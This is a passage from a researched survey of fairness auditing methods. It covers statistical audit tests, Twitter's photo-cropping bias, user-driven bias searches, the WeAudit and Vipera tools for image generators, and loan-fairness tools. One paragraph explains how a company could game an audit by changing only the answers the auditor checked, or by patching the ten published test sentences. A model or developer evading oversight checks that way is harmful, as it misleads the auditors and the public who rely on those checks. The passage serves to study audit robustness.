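The auditor may also test some kinds of comment more often than others, as long as the probabilities are known. Suppose 10% of comments are short, but the auditor wants half of the tests to use short ones because the model seems to make more mistakes on them. Each short comment then gets a weight of 0.1 ÷ 0.5 = 0.2, and each longer one 0.9 ÷ 0.5 = 1.8, which restores the true proportions. When Chugg and colleagues sampled people from health insurance data unevenly by region, their test took longer than with even sampling but kept its guarantee.

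A made-up sentence has no known probability of being drawn, so weighting can't correct for the user's choice of it. But the user can choose the group, the fairness metric and the kinds of comment to test more heavily, and let the software draw the comments. A user who typed "gay" into a template and saw a strange result could check it this way within minutes if enough labelled comments contained the word.

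Testing many groups also requires a correction for the number of tests. If a model is fair to ten groups and a user runs an independent 5% test on each, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. The user can keep the overall risk at 5% by requiring a wealth of 200 for each group instead of 20.

### Letting users write the standard

*Online Fairness Auditing through Iterative Refinement* (Maneriker, Burley and Parthasarathy, 2023) presents AVOIR, a system in which the user writes the fairness rule as a formula, for example that one group's rate of good outcomes must be at least 80% of another's. AVOIR keeps a margin of error around each rate in the formula and reports a verdict once the margins are small enough. The margins stay valid however often the user checks them, so they are wide at first. At 95% confidence, the paper's formula for the margins gives ±73 percentage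 points after 10 observations, ±24 after 100 and ±8 after 1,000.

The way a fairness rule is written can determine whether a test reaches a verdict. Maneriker and colleagues applied AVOIR to COMPAS, a commercial score that US courts have used to predict reoffending. They compared how often COMPAS rated African-American and white defendants who did not reoffend as high-risk. AVOIR reached no verdict on a rule that the African-American rate must be less than 1.1 times the white rate. When they inverted the ratio and required the white rate to be more than 0.9 times the African-American rate, AVOIR found a violation after 3,350 cases, at 90% confidence. The two rules are nearly equivalent, since 1 ÷ 1.1 is about 0.91.

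*Interactive Fairness Auditing* (2025) adds a visual interface in which users select metrics, write rules and revise them while watching charts. In a demonstration on census data, AVOIR could not confirm that the shares of men and women with high incomes differed by less than 0.5. Maneriker and colleagues suppose that the auditor then relaxes the limit to 0.55, and AVOIR confirms the revised rule, which also covers race, after 870 cases. An auditor who does this learns something about the size of the gap but has also chosen a standard because the data could meet it, a risk of revision that the statistics don't remove.

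### Letting an algorithm choose the inputs

*Active Fairness Auditing* (Yan and Zhang, 2022) describes an auditor that uses an algorithm, rather than the user, to choose the inputs. The auditor knows what family of models a company uses, so each answer rules out some members of the family, and the algorithm picks the next input to narrow down the gap between two groups' rates as fast as possible. Estimating that gap to within ε with a random sample takes on the order of 1/ε² inputs. For simple models and well-behaved data, learning the model this way can take far fewer. The reduction would probably be much smaller for a model as flexible as BERT, because ten answers would leave an enormous range of possible models.

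More recent work extends these audits. *Efficient Active Auditing of Multi-Group Fairness with Bias Probes* (2026) covers several groups at once and records both the size of the gap and which group the model favours. *Sequential fairness auditing with limited output access* finds that seeing a model's scores as well as its labels can greatly reduce the number of inputs needed for some metrics, but helps little when the model is close to the limit.

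Yan and Zhang also consider a company that changes its model after the audit while keeping every answer the auditor saw. In their example, the auditor tests a random half of a group's cases and estimates the gap accurately. The company can then shift the true gap by as much as 50 points by changing its answers on the other half. A developer could evade a test of ten published sentences even more easily, by correcting the model's answers to those ten and changing nothing else.

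## Twitter's photo cropping and how ordinary users decide what to test

Statistical audits like these need labelled data and somebody to plan them. The Twitter users who began testing the site's photo previews in September 2020 had neither, but any of them could post a picture and see which part the software kept.

When a photograph was too large for the preview window, Twitter showed only part of it, and readers had to click to see the rest (Masters of Media, *Who gets previewed?*, 2020). *Image Cropping on Twitter* (Yee, Tantipongpipat and Mishra, 2021) describes how the software chose which part to show. A model trained on records of where people look gave each point in the picture a saliency score, a prediction of how strongly it would draw the eye. The software then cropped the picture to keep the highest-scoring point in view.

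### Swapping the positions and the ties

The first test happened by accident. Colin Madland, a PhD student, was tweeting that the video service Zoom had failed to recognise a Black colleague's face. His screenshot showed the two men side by side, but Twitter's preview showed only Madland, who has lighter skin. When he swapped the two halves and posted the picture again, the preview still showed him.

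Other users joined in, and *Everyday algorithm auditing* describes what they tried. One made a long image with Mitch McConnell, then the Senate majority leader, at one end and Barack Obama at the other, so that the preview had room for only one of them. It showed McConnell whichever end he was at. Somebody suggested that McConnell's red tie might explain the result, so the user swapped it with Obama's blue one, and the preview still showed McConnell. People then varied the background, contrast and number of faces, and posted cartoon characters and dogs. A Twitter engineer told them that the software did not use face recognition.

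These edits were good tests of two other explanations, position and tie colour, and ruled out both. But the portraits still differed in expression, lighting, age and much else. Li, Kingsley and colleagues (2023), in *Participation and Division of Labor in User-Driven Algorithm Audits*, quote a user who proposed darkening McConnell's face and lightening Obama's. That would have come closest to isolating the effect of skin colour, much as swapping one word in a sentence isolates that word's effect.

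All the McConnell tests also used the same two men. A crop of two people has to leave one of them out, so bias shows only in a pattern across many pairs.

One user ran 92 trials with portraits from a research collection to look for a pattern. On a plain white background, the crop favoured Black faces over white ones. With 92 trials, the margin of error is about 10 percentage points either way, so a modest lead for either group could be due to chance.

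### Twitter's 10,000 pairs

Twitter replied to the McConnell example that it had not found "evidence of racial or gender bias" in its own testing, Texas Public Radio (2020) reported. The company had run 200 trials for each pair of demographic groups in that testing, according to its *Transparency around image cropping and changes to come*.

Yee and colleagues, who worked at Twitter, then ran a much larger test. They collected photographs of celebrities from Wikidata, a public database that also records gender and ethnic group: 621 Black women, 1,348 Black men, 213 white women and 606 white men. To compare two groups, they drew one photograph at random from each, joined the two side by side and recorded which one contained the highest-scoring point. They did this 10,000 times for every pair of groups. Their standard was demographic parity, which here means each group's photograph should contain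 that point half the time.

The paper gives the result for white women against Black men, and Twitter's *Sharing learnings about our image cropping algorithm* (2021) gives the other results as differences from an even split.

| Comparison | Share of pairs won by the first group | Loser's share ÷ winner's share |
|---|---|---|
| Women against men | 58% | 0.72 |
| White against Black | 54% | 0.85 |
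| White women against Black women | 57% | 0.75 |
| White men against Black men | 52% | 0.92 |
| White women against Black men | 63.5% | 0.57 |

The users were right that the crop favoured white faces, but their best-known example made the advantage look much larger than it was. If twenty people had each paired photos of a different white man and a different Black man, about ten of the previews would have shown the white man at the 52% rate. This estimate is rough because the users posted long images with blank space in the middle, and Twitter laid out its pairs differently.

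The largest gap favoured women over men, and few users had looked for it. A tester could easily have concluded that the crop favoured men. The newsletter MidRange describes two tries in which the crop chose a man over a woman. If the crop chooses the woman in 58% of pairs, it will choose the man twice in a row about one time in six.

Whether these gaps count as unfair depends on the tolerance. Yee and colleagues define disparate impact as occurring when a ratio like those in the last column is 1 − ε or less, but they set no value for ε. Under the common rule that one group's rate must be at least 80% of the other's, the crop passes on race overall but fails on gender and on race among women.

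The paper's margin of error is 1 point either way, which makes even the 52% statistically significant. But this margin covers only the random pairing of the photographs, not the choice of photographs. The standard formula for comparing two ranked samples suggests a margin of up to about 3 points for the two groups of men, so their 2-point gap might disappear with a different set of celebrities. The 7-point gap between white and Black women is less likely to disappear.

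The later results also help explain why Twitter's first test found nothing. With 200 trials, a 54% rate would fail to reach statistical significance about four times in five, and a 58% rate nearly four times in ten. Twitter had tested for race and gender differences before users did, but with too few trials to get a reliable result.

### Contrast and the single highest score

In September 2020 one user guessed that the model preferred faces with more contrast between the features and the skin. Yee and colleagues later offered a similar explanation, that light skin stands out against the dark backgrounds in most of the celebrity photographs. When the researchers scored each photograph separately instead of joining them, the model favored Black men over white men and the white advantage among women shrank, while the gender gap stayed. The surroundings therefore affected the racial gap. The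 explanation also fits the user's 92 trials, in which the background was white and the model chose Black faces more often.

The researchers call the explanation speculative and say contrast would not excuse the gap. They did not examine whether the eye-tracking records contributed to the gap.

The software also amplified small differences in score. Faces in a group photograph often have nearly equal scores, but the software used only the highest, so a slight advantage decided who appeared in the crop. Yee and colleagues call this "argmax bias", after the mathematical term for picking the option with the highest value. They note that a popular picture would spread the same choice to a large audience, since everyone who posted it got the same crop.

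### What parity left out

In January 2019, more than a year before the McConnell tests, the technology site VentureBeat tweeted a picture of two women and two men. The preview cut off both women's heads and showed their chests, but kept the men's heads. A user complained, but few people ran their own tests.

Demographic parity can't detect this problem because it records which person the crop favours, not which part of the body. So Yee and colleagues checked 100 photographs of each gender, choosing tall pictures with more than one salient area. At most 3 in 100 crops missed the head, usually because of something like a badge or the number on a sports shirt, with a similar pattern for men and women. This is good evidence that the fault was rare, but with only 100 photographs per gender, the true rate could be as high as 8%, and the check could easily miss a difference between women and men.

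The researchers argue that even a rare, accidental crop of this kind can do harm. People who see a woman's body without her head don't know that a shirt number caused the crop, and they see it in light of a long history of treating women as sexual objects. Being chosen by the crop also isn't always an advantage. Appearing in the preview means something different in a photograph of two software engineers than in one of two criminals, but a parity measure counts both cases the same way.

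Using parity as the measure also assumes that software should choose the crop. Twitter concluded that "how to crop an image is a decision best made by people". In May 2021 it launched previews that showed standard-sized photographs in full, and Engadget's *Twitter has stopped cropping image previews on the web, too* reported the same change on the website that November.

Twitter promised to rely less on automatic cropping in October 2020, in the same post that said its analyses had shown no bias, so the measured gaps did not prompt its initial decision. A team that looked only at the parity results might have tried to repair the model. The case for removing it rests on a judgement that people should control how they appear, which would apply even if the model favoured each group exactly half the time.

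### Ten thousand people, mostly one tweet each

Li and colleagues collected 11,323 tweets about the cropping from 10,160 people, only 5.9% of whom tweeted more than once. The researchers sorted a sample by hand according to what each tweet contributed, then trained a classifier, which was 88% accurate, to sort the rest.

| Role of the tweet | Share |
|---|---|
| Escalation: an emotional reaction | 69.2% |
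| Evidence collection: the result of a test | 9.7% |
| Contextualization: a link to wider social or technical issues | 8.1% |
| Hypothesizing: an explanation or an idea for a test | 5.7% |
| Amplification: tagging other people or sharing news | 4.7% |

So perhaps 1,100 tweets reported evidence. Nobody can calculate a rate from these, because Li and colleagues analysed the text but not the pictures. People also chose which results to post, and were probably less tempted to share a preview that kept the Black face, so even a full count would tend to exaggerate the gap.

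The work was also poorly coordinated. The tweets formed 883 separate conversations, so someone reading one could easily miss a test already settled in another. Seven of the ten most prolific contributors had a research or technical background, so the audit was not purely the work of laypeople.

Li and colleagues argue, plausibly, that the emotional tweets mattered because they drew the attention of journalists and the company. But attention is a poor guide to whether a complaint is correct, as two complaints about review sites in *Everyday algorithm auditing* show. Business owners accused Yelp of hiding good reviews of firms that refused to buy advertising, and filed nearly 700 lawsuits without proving it. Guests on Booking.com found that giving a hotel the lowest mark on every question still produced a score of 2.5 out of 10. Anyone could check this, but it received little publicity.

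### Watching people look for bias

Tweets show what people tested but rarely why they thought of it. DeVos, Dhabalia and colleagues (2022), in *Toward User-Driven Algorithm Auditing*, studied this with 23 people aged 20 to 64, whom they recruited for their varied backgrounds. The study had three parts:

1. In interviews of about an hour, participants searched Google Images while thinking aloud. They looked for a librarian, a thug, one person nagging another, a beautiful woman and a wedding, all searches in which the researchers expected bias. Then they invented searches of their own.
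2. For 14 days, participants kept diaries of possibly harmful behaviour in any online system, including YouTube, Facebook and Twitter. Twenty-two people sent in 160 reports, 74 from everyday use and 86 from deliberate searching.
3. In four workshops, groups of three to five discussed some of the diary reports, picked one and wrote a fuller report on it together.

DeVos and colleagues built a three-stage model from this material. In search inspiration, people get an idea of where to look. In sensemaking, they decide whether the output is biased or harmful. In remediation, they try to avoid the problem, publicise it or get it fixed. People move back and forth between the stages. For example, someone thinking about how to fix a result may start to doubt that it was biased.

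People's existing knowledge and beliefs influence every stage, and so does the design of the system. For example, Google Images shows results in a grid, which makes it easy to notice that nearly everyone in them looks alike. Its suggested searches also gave participants ideas, such as when "wife" kept appearing after "nagging".

### How experience guides the search and the verdict

Seventeen of the 23 participants drew on their own background, people they knew or things they had seen in the media. One searched for "gamer" after talking with a partner about how few women were in the gaming community. Another searched for a maid because of *The Help*, a film about Black domestic workers. A participant who described herself as plus-size looked at pictures of a "group of people" and noticed the lack of larger bodies.

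Experience also affected how people interpreted similar results. After searching for "beautiful woman", one participant concluded that every race was represented, while another saw nobody "with different skin tones". A third thought women should wear makeup, a view she traced to her mother, so she saw no harm in the pictures showing women wearing it. When results included one or two pictures of a minority group, some people considered them diverse, while others thought the group was badly under-represented.

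DeVos and colleagues conclude that people's experience strongly influences which biases they can identify, and recommend recruiting auditors with varied experience. They also warn of confirmation bias. Some participants searched for a term because they expected a particular bias, then said, with little or no evidence, that they had found it.

### What the groups added

Workshop participants asked about explanations that a single report had not ruled out. One group discussed a search for "pretty ear piercings" that had returned only pictures of white women, and a member wondered whether the pictures came from a company's advertisement. Another group discussed a complaint that YouTube kept recommending videos about game design by and for men. They asked about the user's age, gender and search history, and whether personalised advertising was on.

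Members also contributed experience that the others lacked. When a group discussed how search engines present disability, one member described searching for symptoms while a child in the family was being diagnosed with autism. But groups can also agree too easily. The researchers saw members of one workshop form a shared identity around the earrings report, and they note that a group with similar backgrounds may miss things. In another workshop, people thought about missing information only when the report form prompted them to.

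DeVos and colleagues call collective work "invaluable", but they did not have individuals and groups judge the same reports. The workshops show that groups raise useful questions, but they don't show that groups reach more accurate verdicts than individuals.

### Finding a bias or expecting one

The best evidence that experience reveals what experts miss is a case cited in *Everyday algorithm auditing*. A company spent months checking its image-captioning system for gender and racial bias. After release, users found that it labelled mosques and synagogues as "churches", a bias the developers had not thought to test for. In the interviews, the researchers chose the wedding search because it showed mostly Western, Christian ceremonies, but some participants also noticed the absence of disabled people, which the researchers had not anticipated.

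The racial gap in Twitter's cropping is weaker support for this view, since the company had already thought to test for it. The crops that cut off women's heads are a better example, because to notice the problem, someone had to look at the picture as a person would, rather than check which of two faces the crop kept.

There is also evidence that people see what they expect, but participants did not always do so. Five expected a bias and reported finding it, while five expected one and were surprised by the results. One of those surprised had searched for "cooks" and "cooking", expecting mostly women, and decided that the pictures fitted no stereotype. Expectations can also hide a bias. Seven participants thought search results should reflect reality and concluded that the ones they saw were probably accurate. One of them saw pictures of mostly women and inferred that women must dominate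 the field.

The study can't show how often these verdicts were right, because nobody independently counted the people in the pictures. Its design also encouraged participants to find bias, because they began with searches the researchers had chosen for that purpose and earned $5 for each diary report, up to $30. None of the volunteers described themselves as very conservative, so some kinds of experience were probably missing.

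On this evidence, experience is a better guide to choosing what to test than to interpreting the result. Searching where one expects a problem, known as the positive test strategy, can be efficient, but it needs a check that could prove the tester wrong. Fourteen participants made such checks themselves by comparing searches, for instance "good neighborhood" and then "bad neighborhood". Tools can make this easier. IndieLabel lets users check a suspicion against many real comments, and WeAudit, a later tool for testing image generators, lets them compare the results of different prompts.

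An experiment could measure the two effects separately. People with different backgrounds would each write searches, predict the results and then judge them. Other people, who did not know who wrote each search or what that person expected, would count who appeared in the pictures. If experience helps people find bias, their searches about groups they know well should reveal more large gaps than other people's searches about the same groups. If experience distorts their judgement, their verdicts should match their predictions even where the counts do not.

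## WeAudit, Vipera and the choice of prompts for image generators

Twitter's cropping software always cropped the same picture the same way. A text-to-image model, which turns a written description (the prompt) into new pictures, normally produces different pictures each time it is given the same prompt, so a tester has to judge a batch. The prompt also leaves most of the picture unspecified. If the prompt is "a doctor", the model fills in the doctor's sex, age and skin colour.

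### From first prompt to report

WeAudit is a website where people with no testing experience can test image generators. Before building it, Deng, Wang and colleagues (2025) watched 11 people test Stable Diffusion, an open-source image generator, using a plain text box. Participants often sensed a problem but struggled to describe it. One compared images for "Rich People" and "Poor People" and noticed that all the poor people wore the same style of clothes, but couldn't explain why that was a problem.

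A session in WeAudit has more structure:

1. The user types a prompt and looks at the pictures. A button opens a second prompt beside the first, so that the user can compare the two sets.
2. A sidebar keeps every earlier prompt with its pictures. Several users noticed a problem only when they went back through it.
3. A user who is stuck can open worked examples, three at a time, from a collection of 50 based on expert audits. One pairs "A politician giving a speech" with "A politician's secretary giving a speech". Each example explains why the pictures could be harmful and asks the user to think of prompts that could harm them or people they care about in a similar way.
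4. A chart shows which groups and types of harm other users have reported, and marks the neglected ones.
5. A report form asks what the user saw, why it could be harmful and to whom, and what the pictures would look like if somebody fixed the problem. The user adds tags for the group and the type of harm.
6. The report goes to a forum for comments, and other people answer a short survey about whether they understand it.

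Users open the form when they believe they have found harm, so a comparison that showed nothing wrong leaves no report.

### Forty-five students and 164 reports

Deng and colleagues tried WeAudit with 45 students from two classes at a US university. After a ten-minute introduction, the students spent 40 minutes testing Stable Diffusion, and they could use the forum for another three weeks. They submitted 164 reports, 74% of which compared the results of different prompts, and spent 82.6% of their testing time on the comparison page. This shows that students liked comparing prompts, but because everyone had the comparison feature, the study doesn't show how many problems they would have found without it.

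The students explored about five sets of prompts for each report, or roughly 820 sets in total. Deng and colleagues discuss the unreported sets as a question of fair pay, since a company that paid per report would not pay for most of the work. The unreported sets also affect how strong a report is as evidence. One student's comment mentions six pictures for a prompt. If the model draws a woman half of the time for each of two prompts, two sets of six pictures will still differ by three or more women in about 15% of comparisons. Someone who tries five such pairs has a 55% chance of seeing at least one gap that large, and could write a convincing report about it. Running the same pair again would catch most of these false alarms, because a gap of that size in the same direction would recur only 7% of the time.

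The students attached 205 tags for affected groups, of which 37.1% were for race and 31.7% for gender. Twelve students said the chart of neglected topics had nudged them towards less explored subjects, and one tested prompts about disabled people for this reason. But another said that other people's posts made them want to submit "something similar". There was no comparison group working without the chart, so it is unclear whether the chart made the reports more varied overall.

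### "Indian people" and "Pakistani people"

One student from Pakistan typed "Pakistani people" and thought the pictures looked fine. But their quality was much worse than that of the pictures for "Indian people". The student reported this as "unfair for people like me who come from Pakistan".

The comparison gave the student a standard they had lacked for how good the pictures could be, and the two prompts differ by only one word. But the student had seen only one small batch for each prompt, and knew which prompt had produced each batch when judging them. A stronger test would generate 50 pictures for each prompt, shuffle them, and ask people who could not see the prompts to rate their quality. It would also include other nationalities. If the pictures of Pakistanis were as good as those of Nepalis and Norwegians, the result for India would be the odd one. "People from India" would also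 be a safer wording, since "Indian" can mean Native American.

Few people would defend the gap if it survived such a test, but disputes about who should appear in a picture are harder to settle. Comparing the pictures from two prompts can also hide a fault that both sets share. In *I don't see myself represented here at all*, Ghosh, Lutz and Caliskan (2024) used a later version of Stable Diffusion to generate 50 pictures for each of many prompts, including "a front-facing photo of a person from Pakistan", and showed them to people from the countries concerned. A woman from Pakistan said that almost all the people looked rural, and a man from India said much the same about the pictures for his country.

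The Indian man thought it made sense for most of the pictures to be rural, because most Indians live in the countryside, but he had expected one or two to show city people like himself. He saw none in two sets of 50. If the model drew city people even 5% of the time, the chance of seeing none in 100 pictures would be less than 1%. His complaint is therefore well supported, as long as he could tell from a portrait where somebody lived.

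He could also judge the pictures without a second prompt, because he knew the country. *AI's Regimes of Representation* (2023) describes how to use such knowledge earlier, when choosing what to test. Focus groups in Bangladesh, India and Pakistan wrote culturally specific prompts together, then discussed the pictures.

### Comparing models instead of prompts

Testers can also keep the prompt fixed and change the model. In *Seeing Twice*, Kunzler Maldaner, Deng and colleagues (2025) gave 15 volunteers a tool called MIRAGE, which first showed eight pictures from one model and then 32 from four models, including the first. One volunteer asked for "An intern working in the city of Pittsburgh" and at first noticed only that everyone was outdoors. With pictures from all four models on screen, the volunteer saw darker-skinned people in construction clothes and lighter-skinned people in office clothes.

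Any pattern is easier to see in four times as many pictures, and the volunteer was also looking for a second time. Showing other people 32 pictures from a single model would test whether the variety of models matters. Kunzler Maldaner and colleagues themselves call for controlled experiments. Comparison can also make a model look better. One volunteer "had not noticed how good the first model was" before seeing the rest, but this is little evidence that the first model was good enough.

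Six of the sessions were in Portuguese or Chinese. Bilingual volunteers found that English prompts produced more accurate pictures, a difference that a tester who writes only in English would miss.

### Why examples and reports went together

Students in the WeAudit study took over 12 minutes on average to submit a first report, and several said the worked examples had helped them get started. Deng and colleagues found a strong correlation (r = 0.769) between how many examples a student viewed and how many reports the student submitted per prompt explored. They call reports per prompt a rate of "discovering and reporting" harm, which makes it sound as if examples make people better at finding it.

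Another explanation is that the examples contain prompts that experts had already linked to harmful pictures, and students who viewed many of them often submitted close variations. One student opened the example "professional hairstyles vs. unprofessional hairstyles" and straight afterwards submitted reports on "professional head-shots vs. unprofessional head-shots". Suppose two students are equally good at judging pictures. The first invents 20 prompts and reports four problems, while the second tries ten variations on the examples and reports six. Their rates are 0.2 and 0.6 problems per prompt, and they differ only because the second student started closer to known faults.

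Writing reports could also have led students to open more examples, if they looked there for their next idea after finishing a report. Even if the examples did lead to more reports, the extra reports might be wrong. Each example explains why some pictures are harmful, so a person who reads 27 of them, as one student did, may be quicker to see harm in any difference, including one due to chance.

Researchers could test judgement directly by giving the examples to a random half of the participants and then showing everyone the same sets of pictures. Some sets would come from pairs of prompts with a large measured gap, and others from pairs with none. If the examples improve judgement, participants who read them should report more of the real gaps without reporting more of the gaps that appear by chance.

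Close variations of a prompt can show that a known bias extends to new subjects, but they leave other subjects untested. Two of the 11 people in the earlier study looked at only the first few examples and based most of their prompts on them, much as the practitioners in Ashktorab and colleagues' study reused the sentences they were given.

### What the outside checkers agreed with

Deng and colleagues recruited 84 crowdworkers to check the reports. On average, 80.35% agreed that they could "understand why the reporter finds this AI behavior harmful". But a checker can understand why somebody would object to worse pictures of Pakistanis without knowing whether the model usually produces them, and nobody asked the checkers to rerun the prompts.

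Most of the reports with low agreement were unclear. But in a few cases, the whole research team understood the harm and most of the checkers did not. Deng and colleagues suspect that the people who wrote these reports belonged to groups with few members among the 84 checkers. A developer who kept only the reports that most checkers agreed with would discard these.

The forum let people challenge the evidence. When a student reported a difference between an "angry person" and "angry women", another replied that the men and women had very similar expressions. But only 17 students commented, on 43 of the 164 reports. Industry practitioners who reviewed the results said that comments expressing surprise would help them decide what to fix first, and one explained that such comments predict how people would react on Twitter. Setting priorities this way would favour problems that attract publicity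 over those that do the most harm.

### Awareness after four months

Four months later, Deng and colleagues sent a survey to the 37 students who had agreed to further contact. They report 17 respondents (19 elsewhere in the paper), of whom 15 said the session had changed their awareness of how generative AI might cause harm or perpetuate bias. One respondent had previously thought only of deepfakes and misinformation. About half said they had since looked for bias in AI systems in daily life.

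The 15 respondents are a third of the original class, and students who found the session worthwhile were probably more likely to reply. The survey relied on students' memory of a change, with no measurement from before the session for comparison. It also had no control group, so nobody knows how many students would have become more aware over the same months without the session.

Greater awareness also isn't a fairness verdict, because the researchers asked the students to look for harm and never asked whether the model was fair. To test whether the session made people's beliefs more accurate, researchers could ask them before and after it to guess how many of 100 pictures of "a nurse" would show men, then check whether the second guess was closer to the actual count.

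### Vipera's tree of things to check

A tester can easily judge six pictures by eye, but may want hundreds. In *Vipera* (Huang, Eslami and colleagues, 2026), one auditor describes generating about 300 pictures to compare ten occupations. The paper's tool, also called Vipera, summarises a batch of pictures in a scene graph, a tree of the things that appear in them. For the prompt "A cinematic photo of a doctor", the foreground branch might contain a doctor and a nurse, and the background branch might contain an office.

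The user can attach a criterion, such as the doctor's gender, to anything in the tree and list the permitted answers. An AI model then labels every picture, and a bar chart of the results appears in the tree. Pointing at a bar highlights the pictures it represents. A related tool in *Interactive Discovery and Exploration of Visual Bias in Generative Text-to-Image Models* (2025) has a tree of prompts instead.

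Vipera also suggests criteria and changes to the prompt. It can show two pictures that differ and propose a criterion, for example whether the doctor has a stethoscope. It can also change a word in the prompt, such as "doctor" to "nurse", and apply the same criteria to the new pictures.

In the paper's demonstration, all 15 doctors are men. A model that drew women 18% of the time would produce an all-male batch of 15 about once in 20 tries. The chart is therefore good evidence of a large imbalance, but it doesn't show that the model never draws female doctors. The tree starts from only four randomly chosen pictures and keeps at most five of the details found in them. A detail that appears in one picture in ten has a 34% chance of being in at least one of those four, so users must still look for rare problems themselves.

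### More criteria, fewer bookmarks

Huang and colleagues tested Vipera with 20 students and four expert auditors, who spent 15 minutes with each of three versions. Everyone started with a basic version that could label pictures but had no scene graph or suggestions. Half then used a version with only the scene graph and half a version with only the suggestions, and everyone finished with the full version. They could bookmark any chart or picture they thought worth reporting.

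| Version | Criteria written by AI | Prompts written by AI | Bookmarks per prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | none | none | 1.2 |
| Scene graph only | none | none | 1.2 |
| Suggestions only | 87.2% | 61.8% | 0.9 |
| Full Vipera | 78.4% | 50.8% | 0.8 |

Participants rated their own performance higher with full Vipera than with the basic version (p = 0.04 after correction for multiple tests). The suggestions alone reduced mental effort (p = 0.002). The scene graph alone had no statistically significant effect on performance ratings or mental effort, and some participants found it a burden.

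People used more criteria in every version with guidance, but where suggestions were available, the software had written most of them. Bookmarks per prompt fell, which Huang and colleagues describe as a loss of efficiency, though they acknowledge bookmarks are a rough measure of insight. As in Ashktorab and colleagues' study, the fixed order makes the results hard to interpret. By the third session, people could have given higher ratings because they had practiced, and made fewer bookmarks because they had already found the obvious problems. Huang and colleagues kept the order fixed so that nobody would judge the basic version by what it lacked.

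Many of the findings had nothing to do with fairness. People reported hands with six fingers and dishes floating in the air, and full Vipera led one participant to notice that every picture was taken from the front. So a broader audit may add little evidence about how a model treats different groups.

The AI's labels are a more serious concern. Many participants noticed wrong labels, but only about half tried to correct them, and many ended up trusting the wrong results. One expert said that if he had started with a guided version, he would "probably just rely on AI guidance" and miss what he learned from looking at the pictures.

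*MineTheGap* (2025) describes a system that automatically searches for prompts with biased results. In 40 comparisons, each judged by 30 people who saw 15 pictures per prompt, the prompts it found consistently seemed more biased than random ones. But a collection of the worst prompts can't show how often ordinary prompts produce biased results.

### The prompt the model receives

*Text-to-Image Models and Their Representation of People from Different Nationalities* (Alsudais, 2025) used prompts that paired each of 206 nationalities with the same five everyday activities, including jogging and working on a laptop. DALL-E 3 and Gemini 3 Pro Preview each generated one picture per pairing, for a total of 2,060. People wore traditional clothes in 28.4% of the pictures, most often when the prompt named a country in the Middle East, North Africa or sub-Saharan Africa. Some wore clothes that would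 be impractical for playing football. With only ten pictures per nationality, the study is much better evidence about regions than about any one country.

The models did not always receive the prompt as Alsudais had written it. OpenAI's software expands a prompt before DALL-E 3 draws the picture, and it often added the word "traditional". The word appeared in 50.3% of the expanded prompts for pictures with traditional clothes and 16.6% of the others. Someone who typed a country's name and saw a stereotype could therefore blame the image model when other software had inserted the word. OpenAI's developer interface returns the expanded prompt, so a testing tool could show it beside the pictures.

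Alsudais also had three AI models score how well each picture matched its prompt. Pictures with traditional clothes got higher scores when the prompt named the country, but this advantage shrank or reversed when it didn't. A tool that used such scores to judge pictures could give higher scores to the stereotype its user was trying to find.

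## Credit decisions judged by people without AI training

Bias is harder for an outsider to spot in a loan decision than in a batch of generated images of doctors who are all men, because one applicant's record means little without others to compare it with. Researchers have therefore built tools that let people with little or no AI training view, compare and alter applicants' records. In some studies people judged individual decisions, and in others they chose the fairness metric that a model should meet.

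### Altering the applicant or altering the model

Google's What-If Tool lets a user check whether age decided a loan application. Suppose a lender approves applications that score 0.5 or more, and a refused applicant aged 24 scored 0.46. The user changes only the age, to 34. If the score rises to 0.53, the model would have approved the same application from a 34-year-old.

A user who changes an applicant's age from 24 to 34 learns less if the score stays the same than if it changes. The edited record describes a 34-year-old with a 24-year-old's savings and two years of work experience, and few such people apply for loans. A model that ignores the age field can still reject young applicants far more often than older ones, because it relies on other fields that change with age.

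*Towards Involving End-users in Interactive Human-in-the-loop AI Fairness* (Nakao, Stumpf and colleagues, 2021) presents a tool that lets users edit the model. The researchers designed it after workshops with 12 people in the United States, Britain and Japan, who discussed four invented credit applications. Two of these were nearly identical, but one was approved and the other refused. Participants wanted to compare similar applicants and see how much each fact had counted. When a user opens an application, the tool shows the weight of each field, such as monthly income, and a chart of similar applicants. The user can mark the decision fair or unfair and drag a bar to change a weight.

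### Thirty-five decisions out of 300

The researchers gave 388 people 20 minutes to use this tool on 300 decisions by a model trained on a financial company's records. Participants needed no technical knowledge, but about half said they were familiar with AI, machine learning or statistics.

On average, participants judged about 35 of the 300 decisions, marking 27.8 as fair and 6.8 as unfair. When asked how they had assessed fairness, 26% mentioned affordability (whether the applicant could repay the loan), 16% equality of opportunity, and 15% individual fairness. About two thirds of the 2,637 "unfair" marks went to applications that the model had accepted. This fits with judging by affordability, since someone who does so may call it unfair to lend to a person who can't repay.

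The model also fell short on a common fairness metric, accepting foreigners at 72% of the rate for citizens, below the usual 80% standard. Nakao and colleagues think that participants spotted this, because 24% of verdicts on foreigners' applications were "unfair", compared with 16% for citizens. That is some evidence that they did, but only 14.4% of all the "unfair" marks concerned foreigners whom the model had refused, while 57.6% concerned citizens it had accepted. Those marks don't show whether the participant objected to favouritism or to a risky loan.

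A gap in acceptance rates is also hard to see in a few dozen files. If a model accepts 70% of citizens and 50% of foreigners, and somebody reads the files of 25 citizens and 10 foreigners, the foreigners in that sample will have an acceptance rate at least as high as the citizens' about one time in seven. The tool included charts of acceptances by nationality, which would help anyone who opened them.

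Of the 388 participants, 230 changed weights. When the researchers combined these changes, the foreigners' acceptance rate rose from 72% to 81% of the citizens' rate, just enough to pass. But when they applied each person's changes separately, 115 people improved the ratio and 115 made it worse. These two groups differed over credit risk and the type of loan, but not significantly in the weight they wanted for nationality, so the effect on foreigners was probably a side effect of people's views about lending.

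Another weakness of the combined result is that two similar applicants could be scored by different formulas, which is hard to reconcile with individual fairness. The researchers applied the average weights suggested for an application only to that application, and kept the original weights for applications where nobody had suggested a change.

The verdicts also varied with where people came from. Participants from countries that score high on "uncertainty avoidance", a survey measure of discomfort with ambiguity, marked an average of 7.4 decisions as unfair, compared with 4.5 for the other participants. Five of 18 such cultural comparisons were statistically significant, while chance would produce about one. Most participants lived in Europe, so the study provides little evidence about other regions.

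### Feedback with and without a view of its effect

*Human-in-the-loop Fairness* (Taka, Nakao and colleagues, 2023) describes two follow-up studies that Nakao and Stumpf also worked on. In the first, 58 people without an AI background judged decisions by a more complex model, trained on 70,000 loan applications. They could mark decisions fair or unfair and change weights, but they could not see what their feedback did to the model.

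When a participant marked a decision as unfair, the researchers reversed it, added the case to the training data and retrained the model. They may have misread some participants by doing this, because someone who thinks car ownership shouldn't count may still agree that the applicant should be refused. Of the 49 participants who changed weights, 39 changed the one for car ownership, and the average suggested change was a 63% cut.

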